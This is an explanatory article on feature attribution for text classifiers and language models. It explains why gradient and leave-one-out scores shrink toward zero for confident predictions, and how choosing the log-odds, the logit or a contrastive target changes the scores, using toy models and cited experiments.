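# Explaining confident predictions of text models with feature attribution

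## Attribution scores and confident predictions

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input a score, which is high if the part counted heavily towards the prediction and near zero if it hardly mattered. In many methods, a part that counted against the prediction gets a negative score. For a text model, the parts are words or pieces of words. When a model labels a film review "positive", the scores may help a developer find out whether the label came from the reviewer's praise or from a coincidence in the training data, such as the name of an actor whose films happened to get good reviews.

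When a model is almost certain of its answer, many standard attribution methods give every word a score close to zero, even the words a person would immediately point to. These low scores result from how the model computes the final probability from the text.

### From text to a probability

A text model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often several hundred or more). The LMU lecture notes *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe embeddings geometrically, with words of similar meaning lying close together. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) explains that the stack's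 output has the same shape as its input, with one vector for each token. Each output vector, however, also carries information about other tokens in the text.

Embeddings matter for attribution because, unlike words, they can be changed by very small amounts. Anyone with access to the model can change the embedding of "superb" by one thousandth and measure what happens to the output.

The last step depends on the model's task. A classifier sorts a text into one of a few classes, such as "positive" and "negative". In the usual arrangement, described in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a final layer of weights turns a single output vector into a raw score, called a logit. That vector is either the one at the last position or the one at a special marker that some models add to the text. A classifier with several classes has one logit for each. A model that writes text predicts the next token,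 so it needs a logit for every token in its vocabulary. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), it also uses a single vector, the one at the last position.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a set of logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

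probability of option i = e^(logit of i) / sum of e^(logit of j) over all options j

Suppose a model receives "The film was superb and deeply" and assigns logits of 8, 3 and 1 to "moving", "sad" and "green". If these were the only tokens in the vocabulary, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, if z is the first class's logit minus the second's, the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Solving for z gives z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is called the log-odds.

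At z = 0 the prediction is uncertain, with p = 0.5. At z = 7 it is nearly certain, with p = 0.9991, and raising z further barely changes p. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) gives the slope of a probability with respect to its own logit as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0009 at p = 0.9991.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) use "confidence" to mean the probability of the predicted class, and the same definition works for a predicted token. A confident prediction can still be wrong, since a model could give 0.99 to each of a thousand predictions and get two hundred of them wrong. Wallace and colleagues cite research from 2017 in which the confidence of neural networks at the time far exceeded their accuracy on new examples, and networks can be highly confident even about meaningless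 snippets of text. An attribution explains why the model gave its answer, whether or not the answer is right. For example, a model may well classify a sarcastic review that calls a dreadful film "superb" as positive with p above 0.99, and an attribution can explain that prediction too.

### What an attribution measures

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formally define attribution for a model that turns n input numbers into one output between 0 and 1. An attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the i-th input's contribution to the output relative to a baseline, an input that represents missing information. In a text model, the inputs are the entries of the token embeddings, so a method must combine the contributions of each token's entries into one score, often by adding them. The method also needs a target score, which is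 the number to be explained, such as a probability or a logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as distributing credit or blame for one prediction, and distinguishes it from interpretability, which is a property of the whole model.

Most methods for text compute their scores in one of two ways. Gradient methods use the slope of the target score with respect to each number in the input, which measures how a tiny change in that number would affect the score. Together these slopes form the gradient, and a computer can find them all by running the model forwards once and then passing derivatives backwards through its layers. The simplest way to use them is gradient × input, which scores a token by the dot product of its embedding and the gradient at that embedding, meaning the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

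Perturbation methods measure how removing part of the input changes the model's output. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes or replaces one token, runs the model again and records how far the target score falls. If the confidence is 0.90 with a word and 0.60 without it, the word scores 0.30. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Wallace and colleagues present gradient × input as a shortcut for leave-one-out. It takes the slope at the actual input, extends it in a straight line to the point where the word's embedding is zero, and uses the line to estimate the drop in the model's output. The shortcut is attractive because it takes less computation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that gradient methods need one or a few passes through the model, while perturbation methods need at least as many runs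 as there are features. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 1,000 runs with perturbation, and methods that test combinations of words need more. The shortcut would be exact for a linear model, but neural networks are not linear, and the slope at one point may be a poor guide to the output some distance away.

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer classification, with a separate group for "reference-based" methods. These methods divide up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a reference point. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between the input and the reference point, belongs to this group.

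Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They think much of this disagreement comes from the methods' different assumptions, and that two methods can disagree without either containing an error.

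### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues against settling a disagreement between two methods by choosing the one that highlights the more sensible words. It distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. People can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to checking an explanation against words that annotators have marked as important, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists among the usual measures of plausibility.

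Jacovi and Goldberg invent an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust an answer explained by punctuation marks, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

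Faithfulness is much harder to establish than plausibility. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most authors define faithfulness informally or through particular tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem. One way around this is to start with a model so small that its reasoning is plain from its weights.

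### Two toy classifiers

Take the review "superb, moving film" and two sentiment classifiers that respond only to the words "superb" and "moving". Each word has a presence x, which runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully there). A value in between corresponds to a word with a scaled-down embedding. Both classifiers compute a logit z and then the probability of "positive", p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They differ in how they compute z:

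- Additive model: z = −1 + 4·x(superb) + 4·x(moving)
- Either-word model: z = −1 + 8·min(1, x(superb) + x(moving))

The word "film" has no weight in either model. The −1 is the starting score, so a text with neither of the other words leans slightly towards "negative".

| Words present | Additive model | Either-word model |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" and "moving" | z = 7, p = 0.9991 | z = 7, p = 0.9991 |
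| only one of them | z = 3, p = 0.953 | z = 7, p = 0.9991 |
| neither | z = −1, p = 0.269 | z = −1, p = 0.269 |

In the additive model, the two words are separate pieces of evidence, and each adds 4 points to z. In the either-word model, they are interchangeable because the min function caps their sum at 1, so once one word is present, the other adds nothing. Real reviews can be similarly redundant. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a positive review that expresses its sentiment in four distinct ways.

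In the additive model, z keeps rising with every word and only the probability levels off, whereas in the either-word model z itself levels off. Both kinds of flattening occur in practice. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reported that in Inception, an image classifier, the scores flattened before the softmax as well as after it.

The prediction clearly depends on the two words, since removing both lowers p from 0.9991 to 0.269 in either model, a drop of 0.730. The two simplest attribution methods, applied to p in the additive model, account for little of this drop. The slope of p with respect to each word's presence is 4·p(1 − p). Since each presence is 1, gradient × input gives each word a score of 4 × 0.00091 = 0.0036, and the two scores together account for 1% of the drop. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0.9991 − 0.9526 = 0.0465, and these two scores together account for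 13%.

In the either-word model, both methods give both words a score of exactly zero. The two presence values add up to 2, so the capped sum stays at 1 after a tiny change to one value or the removal of one word. "Superb" therefore gets the same score as "film", a word the model does not use. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network of this shape to show that gradients and single removals can both miss inputs that matter.

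The same puzzle occurs in full-sized models. Yin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then used gradient × input to explain the softmax probability of its prediction for the sentence "A very funny movie." Every token, including "funny" and the full stop, got a score that rounds to zero at three decimal places. They suspect the cause is saturation, meaning that the target score is flat around the input.

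## Choosing which output to explain

The near-zero scores for "A very funny movie." were computed for the softmax probability. Yin and colleagues could have used the same model and attribution method to explain the log-probability, the log-odds or the raw logit of the predicted class instead. For a confident prediction, the choice of output can make the scores thousands of times larger. It sometimes also changes which words score highest.

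### How the target score scales the gradient

In a model with two classes, let z be the log-odds of the predicted class. By the chain rule, the slope of a target score with respect to a word is the slope of z with respect to the word times the slope of the target score with respect to z. The first factor depends on the network, while the second depends only on p, the probability of the predicted class.

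This second slope is easy to work out for each score:

- Probability: differentiating p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))². This is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is p, times e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 1 − p. The slope is p(1 − p).
- Log-probability: the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, which leaves 1 − p.
- Log-odds: the score is z itself, so the slope is 1.

| Confidence p | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Slope of log-odds |
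|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Explaining log p instead of p therefore barely changes the scores for a confident prediction. At p = 0.9999, a word that adds 4 points to z gets a gradient × input score of 0.0004 for either output, which software that prints three decimal places shows as 0.000. The same word scores 4 for the log-odds. In the additive model, "superb" and "moving" each score 4 for the log-odds, and together they account for the whole rise in z from −1 to 7.

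The same factor, p(1 − p), appears in language models. *TPA* (2025), which presents a method for detecting made-up statements, approximates how each attention head (one of several parallel units that carry information between tokens) changes the probability of the next token. The approximation multiplies the contribution of every head in a layer by this factor.

Leave-one-out doesn't use gradients, but the flat end of the probability curve affects it too. In the review with z = 7, removing "superb" lowered the probability by only 0.047. If the additive model has a third word, "slow", with a weight of −1, the review "superb but slow film" has z = −1 + 4 − 1 = 2. Removing "superb" lowers z to −2 and the probability from 0.881 to 0.119, a drop of 0.762. The word adds 4 points to z in both reviews, yet its score for p is 16 times as large in the second. Its score for log p rises from 0.048 to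 2, while its score for the log-odds is 4 both times. Anyone who compares a word's scores across reviews needs to know whether they are for p, log p or the log-odds.

### Size and ranking

With more than two classes, each logit affects every probability. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the slopes from the softmax formula. The probability of the target t has slope p_t(1 − p_t) with respect to its own logit and −p_t·p_s with respect to the logit of a competitor s. The log-odds can be written as the target's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all competitors, and its gradient with respect to the input is

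gradient of log-odds = gradient of z_t − sum over competitors s of α_s × gradient of z_s, where α_s = p_s/(1 − p_t)

Each weight α_s is a competitor's share of the probability not assigned to the target, so the weights sum to 1. In the earlier example, with logits of 8, 3 and 1 for "moving", "sad" and "green", the target is "moving" and the other two words have a combined probability of 0.0076. "Sad" gets a weight of 0.88 and "green" 0.12.

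Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of log p is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds, however many classes there are. Multiplying the gradient of log p by p gives the gradient of p. At any one input, then, the three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Gradient × input multiplies each of them by the same embeddings, so switching between p, log p and the log-odds multiplies every token's score by the same positive number and doesn't change the ranking.

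A user who needs only a ranking can therefore divide the unrounded scores by the largest one, and the result is the same whichever of the three they started with. This might be enough to recover usable scores for "A very funny movie." It would fail if the log-odds were also flat, as in the either-word model. The next section explains how to tell whether they are.

Leave-one-out rankings agree for a different reason. Log p and the log-odds both rise whenever p rises, so the removal that leaves the lowest p gets the highest score under all three outputs. The scores are no longer multiples of each other, however, so the rankings can differ if a tool ranks words by absolute value. Suppose p is 0.90, removing one word raises it to 0.95, and removing another lowers it to 0.84. The second word has the larger effect on the probability (0.06 against 0.05), but the first has the larger effect on the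 log-odds (0.75 against 0.54).

### What the raw logit leaves out

The raw logit of the predicted class does not belong to this family, because it contains nothing about the competitors. The additive model shows the problem if we rewrite it with a separate logit for each class:

- "Positive" logit: −1 + 4·x(superb) + 4·x(moving) + 6·x(film)
- "Negative" logit: 6·x(film)

The difference between the two logits is still z, so every review gets the same probability as before. But an attribution of the "positive" logit now gives "film" a score of 6 and the other two words 4 each, so "film" ranks first even though it has no effect on the prediction.

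Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, make this argument for any linear classifier. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes the feature's score without changing the prediction or how the model makes it. They propose subtracting the competitors' scores with the weights α_s, and show that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability. They also warn that people often explain the logit without meaning to. PyTorch classifiers usually stop before the softmax, so popular attribution tools explain the logit even with methods designed for the probability.

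A simpler correction is to subtract the average of all the logits. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses this for language models when there is no particular alternative to compare with, and points out that a raw logit can move in the opposite direction to the probability. In the two-logit model, the correction gives "film" zero and the other words 2 each. But it weights all competitors equally, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the one serious rival counts no more than any of the 49,998 implausible ones. Wang and Wang saw this with a classifier of 200 bird species, where subtracting the average of the other classes left the explanations almost unchanged.

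Wang and Wang tested the difference on nine image classifiers. They changed the pixels of 50,000 images slightly in the direction given by each explanation. The changes in the probability matched the changes in accuracy, while the changes in the logit did not, and the weighted contrast raised probability and accuracy the most. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. These results are fairly weak evidence for one explanation over another, because a gradient is by definition the direction in which its own target score rises fastest, so the gradient of p ought to raise p the most.

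The masking experiments are more informative. Wang and Wang took photographs of birds and blurred everything except the regions that an explanation marked as favouring the second most likely species. If the explanation is right, the probability of this species should rise relative to that of the first. With explanations of the raw logit, the second species' share of the two species' combined probability rose from 0.290 to 0.406. With the weighted contrast, it rose to 0.776. Eriksson and colleagues used the same attribution method and found that the share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the raw logit and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast. Both teams used only images where the second species had a probability above 0.1, so the model was never more than 90% confident. It remains an open question whether the gap between the raw logit and the weighted contrast is as wide for nearly certain predictions,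 or for text.

### Methods that average several gradients

The agreement between p, log p and the log-odds holds for a gradient at one input. Integrated gradients combines gradients along a path where p changes, so each target score weights the points on the path differently.

Suppose a method averages the gradients at two points. For each point, the table gives the slope of the log-odds with respect to each word, and the factor that multiplies those slopes when the target score is p or log p.

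| Point | "superb" | "moving" | Factor for p | Factor for log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 6 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For the log-odds, "superb" averages 3.5 and "moving" 2.5. For log p, "superb" still ranks higher, at 3.2 to 1.5. For p, the order reverses, with "superb" at 0.15 and "moving" at 0.50, because the first point has almost no weight. In general, the probability puts most weight on the stretch where p is near 0.5, while the log-probability puts more on the stretch where p is still low. The additive model does not have this problem because its slopes are the same everywhere.

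Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, advise users to pay attention to which output they explain. They write that including the softmax can mute the gradients where the output is close to 1, or amplify them where it is lower. The lower-output gradients are amplified only relative to the muted ones, since the softmax derivative p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

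Yu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a related problem, finding the training documents that taught a model a given fact. The methods they studied add up gradients over all the tokens in a document, each with its own p. If the target score is the log-probability, a token that the model predicts confidently hardly counts, even if it states the fact. The researchers trained a language model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. In one setting, a method that simply compares gradients found 1% of the right documents with the log-probability and 35% with the log-odds. When they also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the log-odds version found all the right documents. These gradients are with respect to the model's weights rather than its input, but the factor 1 − p is the same.

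### The Attribution Contract experiment

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the target score matters in a language model. The "contract" is a statement of what an attribution explains. It has five elements: the target score, what is held fixed, which output is explained, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive a score.

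Nguyen ran this experiment on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then used integrated gradients, with a baseline of all-zero embeddings, to explain the generated tokens three times, changing only the target score. The table compares the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. A Spearman correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and the overlap is the share of the top five tokens that two rankings have in common.

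| Target scores compared | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Nguyen explains the differences through the gradients. The gradient of the raw logit depends only on the chosen token's logit, whereas the gradient of the log-probability also subtracts a weighted average of the logit gradients over the whole vocabulary. This agrees with the derivation above and could account for the first two rows. Nguyen explains the third row by noting that the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the token's own probability. This rescaling can't explain the difference at a single input, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking, so the correlation would be exactly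 1.

The two scores can give different attributions because the gradients are averaged along the path from the baseline to the input, and the rescaling factor, p, varies along that path. With all embeddings set to zero, the model has no question to go on, so the probability of the eventual answer token is probably close to zero at the start of the path. That part of the path would then contribute heavily to the log-probability attributions but very little to the probability attributions. This would fit the finding that these two scores agree least, although Nguyen did not test this explanation.

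Numerical error may also have lowered all three correlations, because two rankings that each contain error tend to disagree more than exact ones would. The scores from integrated gradients should add up to the difference between the target score at the input and at the baseline. When Nguyen checked this on 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy was 56% of the difference with 20 points along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Most of the discrepancy came from the model switching between experts along the path, which makes the output jump in ways that gradients don't capture. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the discrepancy to 17% at 200 points.

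A simple control, computing the three rankings from the gradient at the input alone, would separate these causes. The log-probability and probability rankings should then agree, apart from rounding, and any disagreement with the logit ranking would be due to the competitors. The paper lacks this comparison because all its results use integrated gradients. Nguyen concludes that even scores that always rise and fall together can rank the input tokens differently. That is true of integrated gradients, but not of gradient × input or leave-one-out.

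### Why this token and not that one

The log-odds compares the predicted token with all its competitors together, but a user often has one particular competitor in mind. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "from" matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", and they report that ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". But "from" doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which are equally grammatical.

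A contrastive explanation names the alternative, called the foil, and explains the difference between two outputs:

target score = logit of the predicted token − logit of the foil

Any attribution method can work on this score. The word that favours "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) uses the same subtraction for text classifiers, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) divides the difference among the input tokens by tracking how each one contributes to the logits.

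The difference between two logits equals log(p_target/p_foil), because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, as "film" does in the two-logit model. The difference also has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. A difference between two probabilities lacks this advantage, because both probabilities barely change with the logits when one token has nearly all the probability. With two classes, the logit difference is z. With many classes, it is close to the target's log-odds if the foil holds nearly all the remaining probability.

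Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where grammar determines which is correct. For instance, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" needs "themselves" rather than "herself" because "teenagers" is plural. Across 12 such patterns and two language models, contrastive explanations generally scored the deciding word higher than ordinary ones did, and the advantage tended to be larger the farther that word was from the prediction. Ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. This test assumes that the model uses the same evidence as a grammarian, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it comes closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

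Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred, collecting 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Gradient × input explanations raised their accuracy to 64.0%, and the contrastive version raised it to 65.6%. With leave-one-out, accuracy was 63.1% for the standard version and 64.6% for the contrastive one. They report that the gains from contrast are statistically significant, but the gains are only about 1.5 percentage points.

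The foil has to come from the user's question. A very improbable foil, such as "green" after "The film was superb and deeply", mostly brings out evidence about grammar. If the question suggests no natural alternative, it is reasonable to use the runner-up as the foil, or to explain the log-odds instead, which weights all the alternatives by their probability.

### Matching the score to the question

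The probability is the right target score when someone cares about the probability itself. Suppose a website features a review if the model gives it at least a 95% probability of being positive. Removing "superb" from "superb, moving film" lowers p to 0.953, so the website would still feature the review. For the website's owner, a score of 0.047 is correct and useful, even though it is a poor measure of how strongly the model responds to the word.

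The log-odds is more useful to a developer who wants to know what the model has learned about "superb", because the word scores 4 points whether the rest of the review is enthusiastic or lukewarm. But a large log-odds score can correspond to a change in probability that nobody would notice. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3 points, as much as a fall from 0.91 to 0.5. It therefore makes sense to report the probabilities before and after a removal alongside the scores.

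Rounding can also break the log-odds calculation. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format so coarse that 0.9991 rounds to 1, which makes log(p/(1 − p)) divide by zero. Software can avoid this by using a more precise format and computing the log-odds from the logits, as the target's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the competitors' exponentiated logits.

The log-probability is mainly useful for explaining several output tokens at once, because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole phrase. For a single confident token, it has the same weakness as the probability.

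The raw logit is safe to explain when a classifier has a single output for each label and applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rather than a softmax, because the logit is then the log-odds of that label. In other cases, it suits the narrower question of what raises the evidence for a class, even if the same features also raise the evidence for other classes. Wang and Wang found that explanations of the logit were better at locating the object in an image, while explanations of the probability were better at showing what distinguished it from similar objects. They recommend choosing between the two case by case.

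## Recognising saturation in a gradient explanation

A near-zero gradient score can have several causes. The model may not use the word, or the target score may be flat around the input. Positive and negative slopes may have cancelled out when software combined them into one number, or rounding may have erased a small score. All can produce the same blank heatmap, so telling them apart takes a few extra measurements.

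### From a gradient to one score per token

The standard version of BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, so the gradient for one token is a list of 768 slopes. This list is the plain gradient. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of ways to find and change the parts of a language model behind a behaviour, gives two common ways to turn it into a single score:

- Gradient norm: the length of the gradient vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.
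- Gradient × input: the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding.

If a two-entry embedding is (3, 4) and its gradient is (0.04, −0.03), the gradient's norm is 0.05, but gradient × input is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. With a gradient of (0.03, 0.04), the norm is still 0.05, but gradient × input is 0.25. The norm measures how fast the target score changes when the embedding moves in the most effective direction, even if no real word lies that way. Gradient × input measures only the effect of making the embedding longer or shorter. Unlike the norm, it can be negative, so it can show that a word counted against the prediction.

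Some papers use variants of the norm. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the square root, which keeps the ranking but turns a norm of 0.001 into a score of one millionth.

Another variant adds up the slopes at each position without multiplying them by anything, and it can give zero even when nothing is saturated. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, shows this with an LSTM, a network that reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. He set its weights by hand so that it decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. At every position, the slope for "a" is the negative of the slope for "b", so they always sum to zero. Gradient × input uses only the slope of the letter that is present, and correctly gives each "a" a positive score and each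 "b" a negative one.

### Two places where the output can be flat

The toy classifiers separate two sources of saturation. The table gives the gradient × input score of "superb" in "superb, moving film", which is also the score of "moving".

| Target score | Additive model | Either-word model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0036 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 0 |

Switching to the log-odds z removes the factor p(1 − p) from the gradient. This is enough to fix saturation in the additive model, where the output softmax flattens the probability. In the either-word model, the slope of z is itself zero, so no choice of target score helps.

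Yu and colleagues give a similar warning about their log-odds method for finding influential training documents. They show that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits stays away from zero however confident the model becomes. The gradient with respect to the weights may still approach zero, because it also depends on how the logits respond to the weights. In token attribution, the gradient with respect to the embeddings may approach zero too, because it depends on how the logits respond to the embeddings.

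A user can run into the softmax problem even without choosing to explain a probability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* lists the loss among the usual targets for gradient scores. The training loss for a language model is usually −log p, and its gradient, like that of p, shrinks as confidence rises.

The network's function can flatten at many points between the embeddings and the logits, because many networks contain units that level off for large inputs and every attention layer of a transformer contains a softmax.

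### Saturation in networks with known weights

Hao tested attribution methods on the logits of his hand-built networks, so the output softmax did not affect the results. One network checks whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with other letters allowed in between. It counts letters with tanh units, whose output levels off at 1. The parameter u controls how far into the flat part of the tanh curve these units operate.

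A single unit that outputs tanh(u·x) shows the effect, where x is 1 if a letter is present and 0 if it is absent. The slope at x = 1 is u·(1 − tanh²(u)):

| u | Output at x = 1 | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.0054 |
| 8 | 1.0000 | 0.0000036 |

In the last two rows, the letter raises the output from 0 to almost 1, but its score falls almost to zero. Hao found the same effect in the full network. For the string "accb", which contains the subsequence "ab", gradient × input gave a blank heatmap at u = 8, although the network classified strings the same way as at lower values of u. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64.

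Integrated gradients failed on another of Hao's networks, which reads a string of opening and closing brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next. The answer depends on the last bracket still open, but gradient × input and integrated gradients both gave every bracket a score of zero. Hao attributes this to high saturation in the units that store the brackets. An exact average of the gradients along the path should still account for the change in the output, so the zeros from integrated gradients probably arose because the software sampled a limited number of points, all on flat stretches of the path.

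In these experiments, we know for certain what the network uses. However, Hao chose weights that saturate the units, so the experiments prove that gradient × input can fail on logits but don't measure how often it fails on trained models.

### Saturation in trained models

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* provides the earliest evidence of saturation in a trained text model, an LSTM that predicts the next word in newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. The paper takes 20 passages, gives the model the first ten words of each and multiplies all ten embeddings by a factor α that rises from 0 to 1. In 19 passages, the probability of the next word started near zero, fluctuated at intermediate values of α and was flat by the time α reached 1. In the other passage, the model was predicting the marker for words outside its vocabulary.

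They also give scores for single predictions. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307:

| Method | "the" | "shareholders" | "claimed" | "more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |

The most obvious cue for "than" is the word "more". Integrated gradients gives it by far the highest score, while the plain gradient gives it a slightly negative one. The gradient scores add up to 0.0031, less than 1% of the probability they are supposed to explain.

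The softmax can't be the cause of this. At p = 0.5307, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.249, close to its maximum of 0.25, so explaining the log-odds would only have made the scores four times as large, with a sum of about 0.012. If the probability was 0.01 with all embeddings at zero, the log-odds rose by 4.7 between that point and the actual input. The network itself must therefore be flat near this input, even though the prediction was barely more likely than not. The table doesn't specify how the researchers combined each word's slopes, so the sizes of the two rows are only roughly comparable.

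A very unlikely prediction can have tiny gradients too. In another passage, the model gave the second occurrence of "ual" a probability of 0.0062. Integrated gradients gave the first "ual" the highest score, 0.0042, with "after" second at 0.0020. The plain gradient's highest score was 0.00007, for "after". Here the softmax shrinks the scores, because p(1 − p) is as small for p = 0.0062 as for p = 0.9938.

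The same researchers scaled the brightness of thirty images from zero to normal and ran them through Inception, the image classifier whose pre-softmax scores flattened. For most images, the probability levelled off at about 20% brightness, even when the final probability was well below 1. The outputs of the intermediate layers levelled off too. In one photograph, which the model labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.9966. The researchers hypothesise that the gradients of important features are large early in training and flatten once the model has learned the features well, which would make saturation a normal result of successful training.

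#### "A very funny movie."

The BERT example from Yin and colleagues is harder to diagnose. They exponentiate the gradient × input scores before printing them, so the five near-zero scores all appear as 1.000. The gradient norms are 0.001 for "very", "funny" and "movie" and 0.000 for "A" and the full stop.

Yin and colleagues do not give the probability for this sentence, but it must have been at least about 0.90, because removing the tokens found by another of their methods lowered it by 0.90 on average. At p = 0.90, a gradient norm of 0.001 for the probability would correspond to 0.011 for the log-odds, which would suggest that the network is flat even before the softmax. At p = 0.999, it would correspond to 1, and the small gradient would be due mainly to the softmax. Running the example again with the log-odds as the target would show which explanation is correct.

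The norm did better than gradient × input in this example. Removing the tokens it ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.54 on average, against 0.33 for gradient × input. Yin and colleagues suspect that positive and negative terms cancel out in the dot product, whereas squaring the slopes removes their signs. They did not test this, and cancellation is unlikely to be the main reason the scores are so small. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so with a gradient norm of 0.001 and an embedding of length 1, "funny" could have scored at most 0.001 even without cancellation. Cancellation might still explain why gradient × input ranked the tokens less well.

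Their results for whole datasets are less straightforward. The table gives the same measure, averaged over 200 texts, for BERT and for a BiLSTM, which reads each text in both directions. Higher values are better. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and AGNews contains news articles.

| Model and dataset | Random scores | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.202 | 0.371 | 0.257 |
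| BERT, AGNews | 0.039 | 0.251 | 0.081 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.520 |
| BiLSTM, AGNews | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.345 |

Gradient × input is not much better than random for BERT, but it easily beats the norm for the BiLSTM. Any explanation based on cancellation would have to account for why cancellation affects BERT so much more. Measuring the angle between each token's gradient and its embedding in both models would test this directly, since the dot product of the two vectors is small relative to their norms when they are nearly at right angles.

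#### Recent language models

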